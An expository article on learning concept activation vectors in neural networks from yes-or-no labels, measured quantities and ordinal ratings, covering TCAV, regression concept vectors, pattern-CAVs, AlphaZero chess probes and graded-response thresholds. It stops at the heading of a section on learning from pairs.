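# Learning Concepts in Neural Networks from Graded Labels, Prior Knowledge and Partly Labelled Data

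## How a concept vector is learned from yes-or-no labels

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped" or "bone spur". Researchers use CAVs to find out whether a trained network carries information about the concept and whether its answers depend on it. The standard method learns each concept separately from two sets of examples, one that shows the concept and one that supposedly does not. Later methods accept labels that give an amount or a rank, use existing knowledge of how concepts relate, or learn from collections in which only a few examples are labelled.

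### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous one, using weights set during training, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form a vector, z, which can be very long. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,352 activations after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and 1,049,600 at the last layer of a more recent model.

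None of those numbers necessarily corresponds to "striped" on its own. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys work in which researchers first matched individual units of image networks to concepts, then found that weighted combinations of units represent a concept better. A weighted combination of activations defines a direction in the space of all possible z, and a direction meant to represent one concept is called a concept vector.

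To find a concept vector, researchers usually fit a probe, a simple model that predicts a concept label from z. A concept label records how a concept applies to one example, and it differs from the label of the network's own task. For example, a photograph can have the task label "zebra" and the concept label "striped: yes". The network stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. But because the probe trains separately, as Lee and colleagues note, it may pick up a correlation between activations and the concept that the network itself never uses.

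### From two piles of pictures to a score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the CAV and a way of testing it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst first collects pictures that show the concept, say striped textures, and a set of random pictures. The concept set can be small; for some concepts Kim and colleagues took 30 photographs from an image search engine. The analyst doesn't have to inspect the random pictures, which saves work but means that a striped shirt among them counts as a "no". Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a typical concept in Broden, a much-used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples, while random pictures are available in almost any number.

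The analyst then runs both sets through the network, records the activations $z_i$ at a chosen layer, and gives each picture a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. Next comes a linear classifier, which has one weight per activation (the vector $w$) and an offset $b$. In the version that Wenkmann and Garreau analyse, fitting it means minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

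The first part is large when $w\cdot z_i+b$ has the wrong sign for picture $i$, and the second keeps the weights from growing without limit. (The original software defaults to the slightly different loss of a linear support vector machine.) The points where $w\cdot z+b=0$ form a flat boundary between the "yes" side and the "no" side. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the "yes" side. Dividing $w$ by its length gives the CAV, $v=w/\lVert w\rVert$.

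*FastCAV* computes a concept vector without training a classifier. It subtracts the average activations over all the pictures from the average over the concept pictures. *ConEx* (2026) subtracts the average over the negative pictures instead, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than training a classifier and gave similar vectors. They can prove that these two methods agree only under strong assumptions, including that both groups of activations are Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

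How well the classifier separates pictures it has not seen indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy at 80 to 95%. Whether the network makes any use of the concept is a separate matter, and the second half of the method addresses it. Write $h_k(z)$ for the score that the remaining layers compute for class $k$, such as "zebra", from the activations $z$. The sensitivity score of an input $x$ is the rate at which this class score changes as its activations move along the CAV:

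$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(z+\varepsilon v)-h_k(z)}{\varepsilon}=\nabla h_k(z)\cdot v .$$

The sensitivity is a directional derivative. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations and its "striped" CAV is (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score for one photograph rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 1 per unit of the second, the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. A step of 0.01 along the CAV therefore raises the zebra score by about 0.004.

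Kim and colleagues compute this sensitivity for every input of the class. The TCAV score (the T stands for "testing") is the share of inputs for which it is positive. If the sensitivity to "striped" is positive for 900 of 1,000 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. Only the sign matters, so a sensitivity of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 5.

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both sets are random, so the method needs a significance test. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept directly with random directions. They train 30 CAVs for the concept, train further CAVs to separate one random set from another, and test whether the two groups have the same mean TCAV score. The simpler test works because the random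 group's mean is usually close to 0.5.

### How far to trust the score

In most networks nobody knows which concepts matter, so Kim and colleagues built a test where they could find out. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network that relies on captions should do badly without them, so its accuracy on caption-free pictures gave an approximate ground truth for how much it relied on the image. TCAV scores followed this ground truth closely. All four networks relied mainly on the image for cabs, while for cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the image. When fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about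 the same as guessing.

The significance test was also useful. At one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had scored high for zebras, and the test removed it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies the method, with the same +1 and −1 labels, to systems that grade second-language speech.

A single TCAV score is still unreliable. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same network and concept may give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next because the random pictures differ. Across images, tables, text and image-text models, they found that the variance of the CAV itself falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. This happens because a tiny shift in the vector can flip the sign of sensitivities near zero, and each flip changes the count by one, however small the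 shift.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise splitting the random pictures into several sets and averaging the resulting scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *α-TCAV*. They fit one CAV to all the data and replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote. If the noise in the CAV is Gaussian, a suitable setting gives their score the same average as the multi-run score and no larger variance. On either view, one run gives little evidence about a borderline concept.

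Repeating the procedure does not fix every problem. Nicolson and colleagues show that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode another concept that tends to occur with stripes. They also show that, in a skin-cancer application, the choice of negative pictures could change what the vector meant.

### Built-in concepts, and concepts without names

A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict a set of named concepts and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a user can correct a wrongly predicted concept, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray, and see the answer change accordingly.

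A CAV, by contrast, is limited to what the network happened to learn. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on an ordinary network got 9.3% of concept labels wrong on bird photographs, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for bottleneck models.

Both approaches retrieve a concept that somebody has already named and supplied labels for. In discovery, an algorithm finds the concepts in the activations, for example by clustering pieces of images that produce similar activations. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) sorts methods by this distinction, and *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) draws the same one for language models. A CAV scores one concept specified beforehand, while a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, produces many candidate concepts at once without labels.

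Discovering concepts automatically avoids the need to label examples, but people must still name the concepts afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) gives this as its main limitation, because people have to look at the most strongly activating images to decide what each concept is, which does not scale to large numbers of concepts. Discovery can also be followed by retrieval, as in *ConEx*, which finds its concepts automatically and then computes a CAV for each. Graded labels belong with retrieval, because people must choose a concept such as "striped" before they can rate how striped a cloth is.

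### What a label of 0.7 can mean

Yes-or-no labels often leave out information from the original data. The bird labels that Koh and colleagues used were noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the majority label. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A number between 0 and 1 keeps more of the original information, but only if one knows what the number represents.

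A graded label may be an amount, such as 70% of the full degree of the property. *Fuzzy Label* (2025) uses something close to this, degrees of membership, so one photograph can belong strongly to "scenery" and weakly to "cruise ship". The label may instead be one person's confidence, as Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) read their concept labels in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. It may also be the share of annotators who assigned a label, which *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) uses for emotions in texts. Finally, it may rate how good an example something is. Psychologists call this typicality, and they disagree about how separate it is from degree of membership. An ostrich is wholly a bird but a poor example of one, which suggests two scales, though *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (2007) argues that likeness to a prototype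 can account for both.

A sharp close-up of grey cloth with thin, slightly darker stripes could reasonably be given four different labels for "striped", illustrated here with invented numbers. Measured by contrast, the stripes are perhaps 0.2 as strong as a zebra's. A viewer's confidence that the stripes are there is 0.98, because they are clearly visible. Seven out of ten people may call the cloth striped, while three reserve the word for something bolder, which gives a vote share of 0.7. As an example of striped cloth, it rates 0.3 at best. Blurring the photograph would lower the viewer's confidence even though the cloth is the same, and using stricter annotators would change only the vote share.

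Real annotations show similar differences. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asked individual people for probabilities over image categories and compared their answers with vote shares for the same kind of images. The stated probabilities were spread across several categories even where almost all the votes went to one. Annotators can also express confidence in words. Those who labelled the bird photographs could mark their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins and colleagues found that how these words are converted to numbers affects how well a model performs. For chest x-rays they set uncertain findings to 0.5, which represents uncertainty about whether a finding such as a fracture is present rather than how severe it is.

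Labels that record amounts should give a direction along which stripes get stronger, whereas labels that record confidence could give one along which photographs get sharper. The same ambiguity affects the classifier behind a standard CAV. It can output 0.7 for a new picture, but this is an estimated probability of "yes", learned from labels that didn't record how striped each picture was.

### One objective with three terms

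The standard method and its extensions fit into a single training objective. Let $W$ hold the weights and offsets for all the concepts under study:

$$\min_W\;\sum_{i\in L}\ell(W;z_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,R(W;K)\;+\;\mu\sum_{j\in U}u(W;z_j).$$

The first term is a loss on the labelled examples $L$. The number of these examples is the label budget. The second term is a penalty that grows when the vectors conflict with prior knowledge $K$, for instance when "striped" and "patterned" point in opposite directions although every striped thing is patterned. The third term is computed on unlabelled examples $U$. Semi-supervised methods, which learn from both labelled and unlabelled examples, can use it to penalise different predictions for two pictures with nearly the same activations.

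The factors $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the added terms, and the best values depend on the dataset. For example, Koh and colleagues train one version of their bottleneck model on a weighted sum of a task loss and a concept loss. They chose a concept weight of 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

For a standard CAV, $W$ covers a single concept, every $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and both factors are zero. The penalty on large weights remains, but it contains no information about stripes. The random pictures come from an unlabelled pool, but they enter the first term as "no" examples. The smallest change to this scheme keeps the other two terms at zero, replaces each $y_i$ with a measured quantity, and replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which turns the classifier into a regression.

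## Fitting concept vectors to measured quantities

Pathologists who grade breast cancer look at the size and irregularity of cell nuclei. Sorting tissue images into "large nuclei" and "other" discards most of the information in a measurement of nuclear area. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) therefore replaced the classifier used to compute the CAV with a regression that predicts the measurement itself.

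### Regression Concept Vectors

The method needs a set of $K$ images in which somebody has measured the concept. Image $j$ has a measurement $c_j$, such as the average area of its nuclei, and activations $z_j$ at the chosen layer of the frozen network. Least-squares regression finds the vector $v$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(c_j-v\cdot z_j\right)^2 .$$

This $v$ is the Regression Concept Vector. It replaces the CAV in the sensitivity score $\nabla h(z)\cdot v$, where $h$ is now the network's predicted probability of tumour.

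Since the TCAV score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, Graziani and colleagues proposed a bidirectional relevance score that uses their values:

$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities over the test images, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression accounts for. If $R^2$ is 0.8 and the sensitivities average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, Br is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A concept's score is close to zero if the regression fits badly or if the sensitivities scatter around zero. Graziani and colleagues then divide the scores of all the concepts by the largest absolute value among them, which puts them between −1 and 1.

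Graziani and colleagues tried this on ResNet101, an image classifier that they had trained further on more than 40,000 patches of lymph-node tissue. It correctly classified 92.4% of validation patches as tumour or normal tissue. For the concept measurements, they took 300 patches of breast tissue from a separate collection, in which annotators had outlined the nuclei but not marked any tumours. They averaged six measures over the nuclei in each patch. Three describe shape: area, eccentricity (how elongated a nucleus is) and the Euler coefficient (the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes). The other three describe texture. Contrast is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot in brightness, correlation is high when one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's, and angular second moment is high when the texture is uniform.

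On 300 further patches from the tumour data, contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so higher contrast tended to push the network towards "tumour". Correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, a strong result in the opposite direction. Graziani and colleagues see this as agreeing with the pathologists' grading system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. But the two results are not independent. For a given overall spread of brightness, larger differences between neighbouring pixels mean a lower correlation between them, so a network that responds to one will seem to respond to the other with the opposite sign.

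The Euler coefficient shows why Br includes $R^2$. Its $R^2$ varied widely between reruns and averaged almost zero, which suggests that its vector was little better than a random direction. Graziani and colleagues repeated the scoring 30 times and tested whether the mean TCAV score differed from 0.5 and the mean Br from 0, with a threshold of 0.01. The Euler coefficient reached that threshold on TCAV (p = 0.01) but not on Br (p = 1.0), because the TCAV score includes no measure of how well the vector fits the concept. For eccentricity, which the regression also fitted poorly, the p-values were 0.02 on TCAV and 0.30 on Br.

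The rescaling makes Br scores hard to compare between studies. Some concept always gets 1 or −1, even if every concept in the comparison is irrelevant. The 0.25 for contrast means a quarter of the score for correlation, and if Graziani and colleagues had left correlation out, contrast would have scored higher with the same network and vector. Br is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. If every sensitivity were 100 times larger, the mean and the standard deviation would both grow by that factor and their ratio would stay the same. A small sensitivity that is consistent across images can therefore score higher than a large one that varies.

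*UBS* (2019) applies the same regression to radiomic features, which software computes from medical scans, and argues that existing scores adapt poorly to high-dimensional spaces. Its replacement score samples the surface of a unit ball and, according to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), was meant to overcome shortcomings of both Br and TCAV. All these scores use gradients. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) caution that gradient evidence is correlational and sensitive to differences in scanners, stains and institutions. They ask for a separate check of whether altering a feature changes the prediction.

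### More activations than images

A regression with more unknowns than examples can fit any labels. Suppose a layer has three activations, and two images produce (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). If the concept measures 2 in the first image and 1 in the second, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both predict these values exactly, even though they are at right angles to each other. Nothing in the data favors one over the other, yet a network whose output depends only on the third activation would have a sensitivity of 0 to the first vector and 1 to the second. If the measurements had been 5 and −3, the vector (5, −3, 0) would have fitted them exactly too.

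The same thing happens with real networks. A regression on $K$ images can fit any list of labels exactly, including random numbers, if there are at least $K$ activations and no image's activations are a weighted sum of the other images' activations. The tumour study had 300 images for its regressions. For its 224 by 224 pixel patches, ResNet101 has 100,352 activations after its last convolutional layer and more in earlier ones.

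This makes the $R^2$ values in the study puzzling. Graziani and colleagues write that they computed $R^2$ for all the concept patches, and they describe no split between fitting and test patches. But an unrestricted fit to 300 patches would have given an $R^2$ of 1 for every measure at every layer, and theirs was close to zero for the Euler coefficient. Either they held some patches back or they restricted the regression in a way the paper doesn't describe. This matters for Br because an $R^2$ computed on the patches used for fitting would not show whether the vector is meaningful.

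The safeguard is to compute $R^2$ on examples that played no part in the fit. With $\hat c_m$ for the predicted value of a held-out example and $\bar c$ for the mean of the true values,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}.$$

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* points out that the held-out $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction, is 0 for always predicting the mean, and has no lower limit. For example, if the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the regression predicts 3, 2 and 1, the held-out $R^2$ is 1 − 8/2 = −3.

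A held-out score only detects overfitting. One way to reduce it is pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet101 computes 2,048 features on a 7 by 7 grid, so pooling cuts 100,352 numbers to 2,048. This suits a concept such as average nuclear area, for which it doesn't matter where in the patch the nuclei are. With 300 images, 2,048 features still allow an exact fit, so the regression also needs a penalty. Ridge regression adds $\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2$ to the squared error, which discourages solutions that depend on large weights cancelling each other. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) later used both methods in *Concept attribution*. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports their conclusion that removing the spatial dependencies and adding this penalty improved how well an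 intermediate layer's activations could represent the concepts.

Choosing the penalty strength that gives the best test score would inflate that score. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* describes a way to avoid this when there are few labels. The researchers used ridge regression to predict people's ratings of 900 images from a reduced set of network features. They predicted each image's rating with a regression fitted to the other 899. To choose the penalty, they searched values from 0.1 to 1,000,000 on one network, AlexNet, which they then excluded from the main analysis.

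A sparse penalty, also called the lasso or L1 penalty, adds the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares. This drives many weights to exactly zero, so the regression uses only a small part of the layer.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Measurements of nuclei are scarce because somebody has to outline the nuclei first. In chess, a program can compute a concept's value for any position, which let McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) run regressions on a much larger scale in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so if its activations predict human chess concepts, it can't have copied those concepts from human games.

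McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose hand-written evaluation scores features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own. They took positions from 100,000 archived games, removed duplicates, and for each continuous concept used 100,000 positions for fitting, 30,000 for choosing the penalty and 30,000 for testing. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, each with 16,384 output activations (256 for each of the 64 squares). The regression therefore had about six positions for every weight, too many for it to fit arbitrary labels exactly, and a sparse penalty limited the fit further.

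They fitted one such regression for each concept at every block, and repeated this on copies of the network saved at many points during training. As controls, they regressed the concept on the raw board input to see how much the network's own computation added, and regressed random numbers on the activations to check that the probe couldn't predict just anything.

The most complex concept was Stockfish's total score for a position. From 64,000 training steps onwards, the activations after ten blocks predicted it with a held-out $R^2$ above 0.75. $R^2$ was very low early in training and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. For threats and material imbalance, accuracy in the trained network peaked at an early block and then dropped sharply. The later blocks may have used the information and discarded it, or they may hold it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses. Some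 concepts, many of them involving pawns, were never predictable.

Although the regression was fitted to Stockfish's scores, some of its largest errors reflected a feature of AlphaZero's own evaluation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for this because its search always continues through exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to look ahead a little.

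Because of the sparse penalty, $R^2$ can fall below 1 even when the activations fully encode the concept. Suppose one feature is active on whichever square holds a queen that the opponent can capture. A full set of 64 weights, one per square, would predict the concept perfectly, but a sparse regression may keep only the weights for the squares where captures are most common and miss the rest. A high $R^2$ can also mislead, because the probe, like a CAV, may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. Testing on held-out positions doesn't rule this out if they contain the same coincidences. McGrath and colleagues therefore claim only that activations correlate with concepts, not that they play a causal role.

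### The best predictor and the direction of change

The AlphaZero study aimed to find out whether the network's activations contained information about a concept, so it made little difference which of several equally accurate vectors the regression chose. The choice matters more for a sensitivity score, which is computed by moving the activations along the vector, on the assumption that they move this way when the concept changes. A regression vector can predict the concept perfectly and still point in a different direction.

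Take a layer with two activations, $z_1=c+d$ and $z_2=d$. Here $c$ is the strength of the stripes in a photograph and $d$ is something unrelated, such as the brightness of the background. The two are independent and each has a variance of 1. Least squares gives

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(z,c)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},$$

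where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the activations. The prediction is $z_1-z_2=c$, which is exactly right for every photograph. The second activation gets a weight of −1 because subtracting it removes the background from the first, although it carries no information about stripes by itself.

Now make the stripes stronger by one unit and leave the background alone. The first activation rises by 1 and the second stays where it was, so the activations move along (1, 0). The covariance of each activation with the concept, divided by the variance of the concept, recovers this direction:

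$$a=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,c)}{\operatorname{var}(c)}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the network's output is $z_2$. Its gradient is (0, 1), so the regression vector gives a sensitivity of −1. Stripes therefore seem to count against the class, even though changing them has no effect on the output. The covariance vector correctly gives 0. The usual checks would not reveal the regression vector's mistake. The held-out $R^2$ is 1, and the TCAV score is 0, as far below 0.5 as possible. Br would not reveal it either. The sensitivity is the same for every photograph, so its standard deviation is zero, and with even the slightest variation Br would be a very large negative number.

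The example follows *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which uses terms from earlier work on brain imaging to call $w$ the filter, $a$ the pattern and the unrelated component the distractor. The filter depends heavily on the distractor. If the distractor entered the second activation twice as strongly, so that $z_2=2d$, the filter would change to (1, −0.5) while the pattern stayed at (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues also tested the idea on every neuron of VGG16, an image classifier. A direction learned from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's own weights did, which suggests that distractors matter in real networks as well as in toy examples.

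*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses the same model for concepts inside vision networks and treats a larger signal as greater confidence that the concept is present. If the labels are measured amounts, the signal is better understood as an amount.

A ridge penalty moves the filter towards the pattern. In the example, ridge regression with a penalty of $\gamma$ per photograph gives a vector in the direction $(1+\gamma,\,-1)$. With $\gamma=0$ this is the filter, and with $\gamma=9$ it is (10, −1), which is close to the pattern. But the penalty also makes predictions less accurate. The filter explains all the variation in the stripes, while (10, −1) explains about 55% after the best rescaling and the pattern explains only 50%, because $z_1$ mixes stripes and background in equal parts. A penalty chosen for the best held-out $R^2$ may therefore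 be too weak to give a trustworthy sensitivity score.

The pattern is correct here only because stripes and background are independent. If striped things usually appeared against bright backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance formula would give (1.5, 0.5). The sensitivity of an output equal to $z_2$ would then be 0.5, although changing the stripes alone would still have no effect on it. The regression vector would still be (1, −1) and the sensitivity it gives would still be −1, so both methods would be wrong. Correcting the pattern requires suitable data, such as photographs in which the two properties vary separately. Regression Concept Vectors are filters, so in the tumour study the sign for a nuclear measure could partly reflect other signals that the regression had to subtract to predict that measure.

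### Pattern-CAV

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turned the covariance formula into a replacement for the CAV. With $t_i$ for the concept label of example $i$ and bars for averages over $n$ examples, their pattern-CAV is

$$h=\frac{1}{n\,\sigma_t^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)(t_i-\bar t\,),$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. This amounts to running the regression backwards: it predicts each activation from the label instead of the label from all the activations. Each of these small regressions has one slope and one offset, however many activations the layer has, so the formula has a unique answer even with few examples and needs no penalty. That doesn't make the vector meaningful. Random labels also produce one, and with few examples each slope is noisy.

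If the labels are yes or no, the formula reduces to the difference between the average activations of the two groups, the quick calculation that *ConEx* uses. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) also uses this difference as its main concept direction, in a large medical model that drafts radiology reports, with penalised logistic regression as an alternative. For 17 chest x-ray concepts, a random positive example scored above a random negative one 87% of the time on average.

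Filters and patterns also depend differently on the scale of the activations. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, an unpenalised logistic regression makes its weight 1,000 times smaller to compensate. The corresponding entry in the pattern grows by a factor of 1,000, as it should, because a change in the concept now moves that activation 1,000 times as far. Pahde and colleagues note that people usually train CAVs without rescaling the activations first.

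Testing the method on real networks required concepts whose true direction could be found. Timestamps were added to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, and 20% of the x-rays from one age group were brightened in a set of children's hand x-rays. A third dataset consisted of generated pictures of cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular beak, while all other parts were random. For each image, it was possible to make a copy without the concept, and the difference between the two sets of activations was taken as the true direction.

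Pattern-CAVs lay closer to this direction than CAVs from a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as in the two-activation example. The comparison somewhat favors patterns, because the true direction is itself a difference in activations with and without the concept, and a difference of group means estimates nearly the same thing. The experiments that measure the effects of using the vectors are more informative.

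A network has to rely on the defining part in the bird dataset, since nothing else predicts the class. Its TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs gave an average distance from 0.5 of 0.5, the maximum, for VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0. CAVs from classifiers gave smaller average distances for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, although most of those classifiers recognised the concept in over 90% of unseen images. Every method reached the maximum for ResNet18, where the sensitivity was spread over the whole image, so noise from irrelevant regions had less effect on the total.

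Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to make networks stop relying on the timestamps. They trained each network further with an added penalty on the square of its sensitivity along the concept vector. The penalty only helps if the vector points the right way. They tested the corrected networks on images that all carried a timestamp:

| Network | No correction | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Pattern-CAV |
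|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain for VGG16 is very large, and accuracy on images without timestamps fell by only two percentage points. Elsewhere the pattern-CAV beat logistic regression by one to five points, and the difference was statistically significant only for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. With brightness as the concept, logistic regression matched the pattern-CAV on EfficientNet-B0 and narrowly beat it on the Vision Transformer. For adhesive bandages that were already in the skin images, all the vectors gave almost the same accuracy, but the bandages hadn't reduced the uncorrected networks' accuracy much.

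Pahde and colleagues consider filters better than patterns for deciding whether a concept is present, which a concept bottleneck model built on an existing network has to do. With measured labels, it likewise makes sense to use a penalised regression and its held-out $R^2$ to find out whether a layer encodes the quantity, and the covariance pattern to compute sensitivities.

The evidence for the second half of that advice is indirect, because all the experiments with pattern-CAVs used yes-or-no labels. Pahde and colleagues leave other kinds of label to future work, although their formula accepts any number. The formula, like least squares, assumes that equal steps in the label correspond to equal steps in the activations. Nuclear area at least has a fixed unit, but a pathologist's grades of 1, 2 and 3 give only an order, not the distances between grades.

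## Learning from ratings and comparisons

On the PHQ-8, a screening questionnaire for depression, people rate how often they have had each of eight symptoms in the past two weeks. The answers "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day" are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose they typically mean 0, 3, 9 and 13 days (invented numbers). The steps between them are then 3, 6 and 4 days, but the scores make every step equal to 1. The scores therefore give the order of the answers but not the distances between them. Least-squares regression nevertheless treats the scores as amounts, so it fits the step from 0 to 1 as if it were the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

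The numbers used to code the ratings can change the direction of a concept vector. For example, four photographs rated 0, 1, 2 and 3 for stripes might have activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1), where the second activation responds only to the boldest stripes. Least squares gives the vector (1, 0), which predicts all four ratings exactly. If the top rating is coded as 10 instead of 3, the exact solution becomes (1, 7), even though the photographs are in the same order and nothing in the ratings favours either coding. If the network's output equals the second activation, its sensitivity to stripes is 0 with the first coding and 0.99 with the second, after scaling the vector to length 1.

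### Learned thresholds

A graded-response model, which psychologists use to analyse questionnaires, treats each rating as a range on a continuous scale and learns where one range ends and the next begins. If $\theta$ is an example's position on the scale, the probability that its rating $y$ is at least $k$ is

$$P(y\ge k)=\sigma(a\theta-b_k),\qquad k=1,2,3,\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The thresholds $b_1<b_2<b_3$ need not be evenly spaced. The discrimination $a$ sets how steeply the probabilities rise with $\theta$. Since $\sigma(0)=0.5$, a rating of at least $k$ becomes more likely than not once $\theta$ passes $b_k/a$.

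Subtracting consecutive cumulative probabilities gives the probability of each rating. With $a=1$, thresholds at −1, 0.5 and 3, and an example at $\theta=1$, the probabilities of a rating of at least 1, 2 and 3 are 0.88, 0.62 and 0.12. The ratings 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have probabilities of 0.12, 0.26, 0.50 and 0.12. The ranges for ratings of 1 and 2 are 1.5 and 2.5 wide on the $\theta$ scale.

To learn a concept vector this way, one sets $\theta=v\cdot z$ and adjusts $v$ and the thresholds together to minimise the negative log probability of each example's actual rating. For a single concept, $a$ is redundant because a longer $v$ has the same effect. Recoding the top rating from 3 to 10 now changes nothing, since the formula uses only the order of the categories. The model still assumes that the same direction applies at every threshold. If a network detects faint stripes with some activations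 and bold stripes with others, no single $v$ will describe both the step from no stripes to faint ones and the step from faint to bold well.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, used learned thresholds to predict PHQ-8 answers from recorded interviews. Their network computes one severity $\theta$ per person for all eight questions, and each question has its own discrimination and thresholds. They compared this with eight separate classifiers that ignore the order of the answers. On the 56 test interviews, the average error in the total score, which runs from 0 to 24, was 3.30 points with thresholds and 3.48 with the separate classifiers. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 when every prediction matches the true total, was 0.762 and 0.743 respectively.

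The coefficient's standard deviation between training runs was about 0.02, as large as the gain, although the coefficient improved in every version of the model that included the transcript. The separate classifiers also use neither the order of the answers nor the shared severity scale, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the thresholds.

Tang and colleagues report that tiredness has a low first threshold and appears at mild severity, while psychomotor change (slowed or restless movement) has a high one. They write that nobody supplied this ordering to the model, but it was largely present before training because they set the starting thresholds from how often people gave each answer. Over the whole dataset, 30.5% of the answers about tiredness and 74.5% of those about psychomotor change were "not at all". These frequencies correspond to starting values of about −0.82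 and 1.07, and the values after training were −1.03 and 0.88.

Tang and colleagues weight the training loss by the number of categories between a possible answer and the true one, which again treats the categories as equally spaced. They note this and rely on the thresholds to learn unequal spacing. Training a concept vector on the plain logarithmic loss above avoids the problem.

### Learning from pairs

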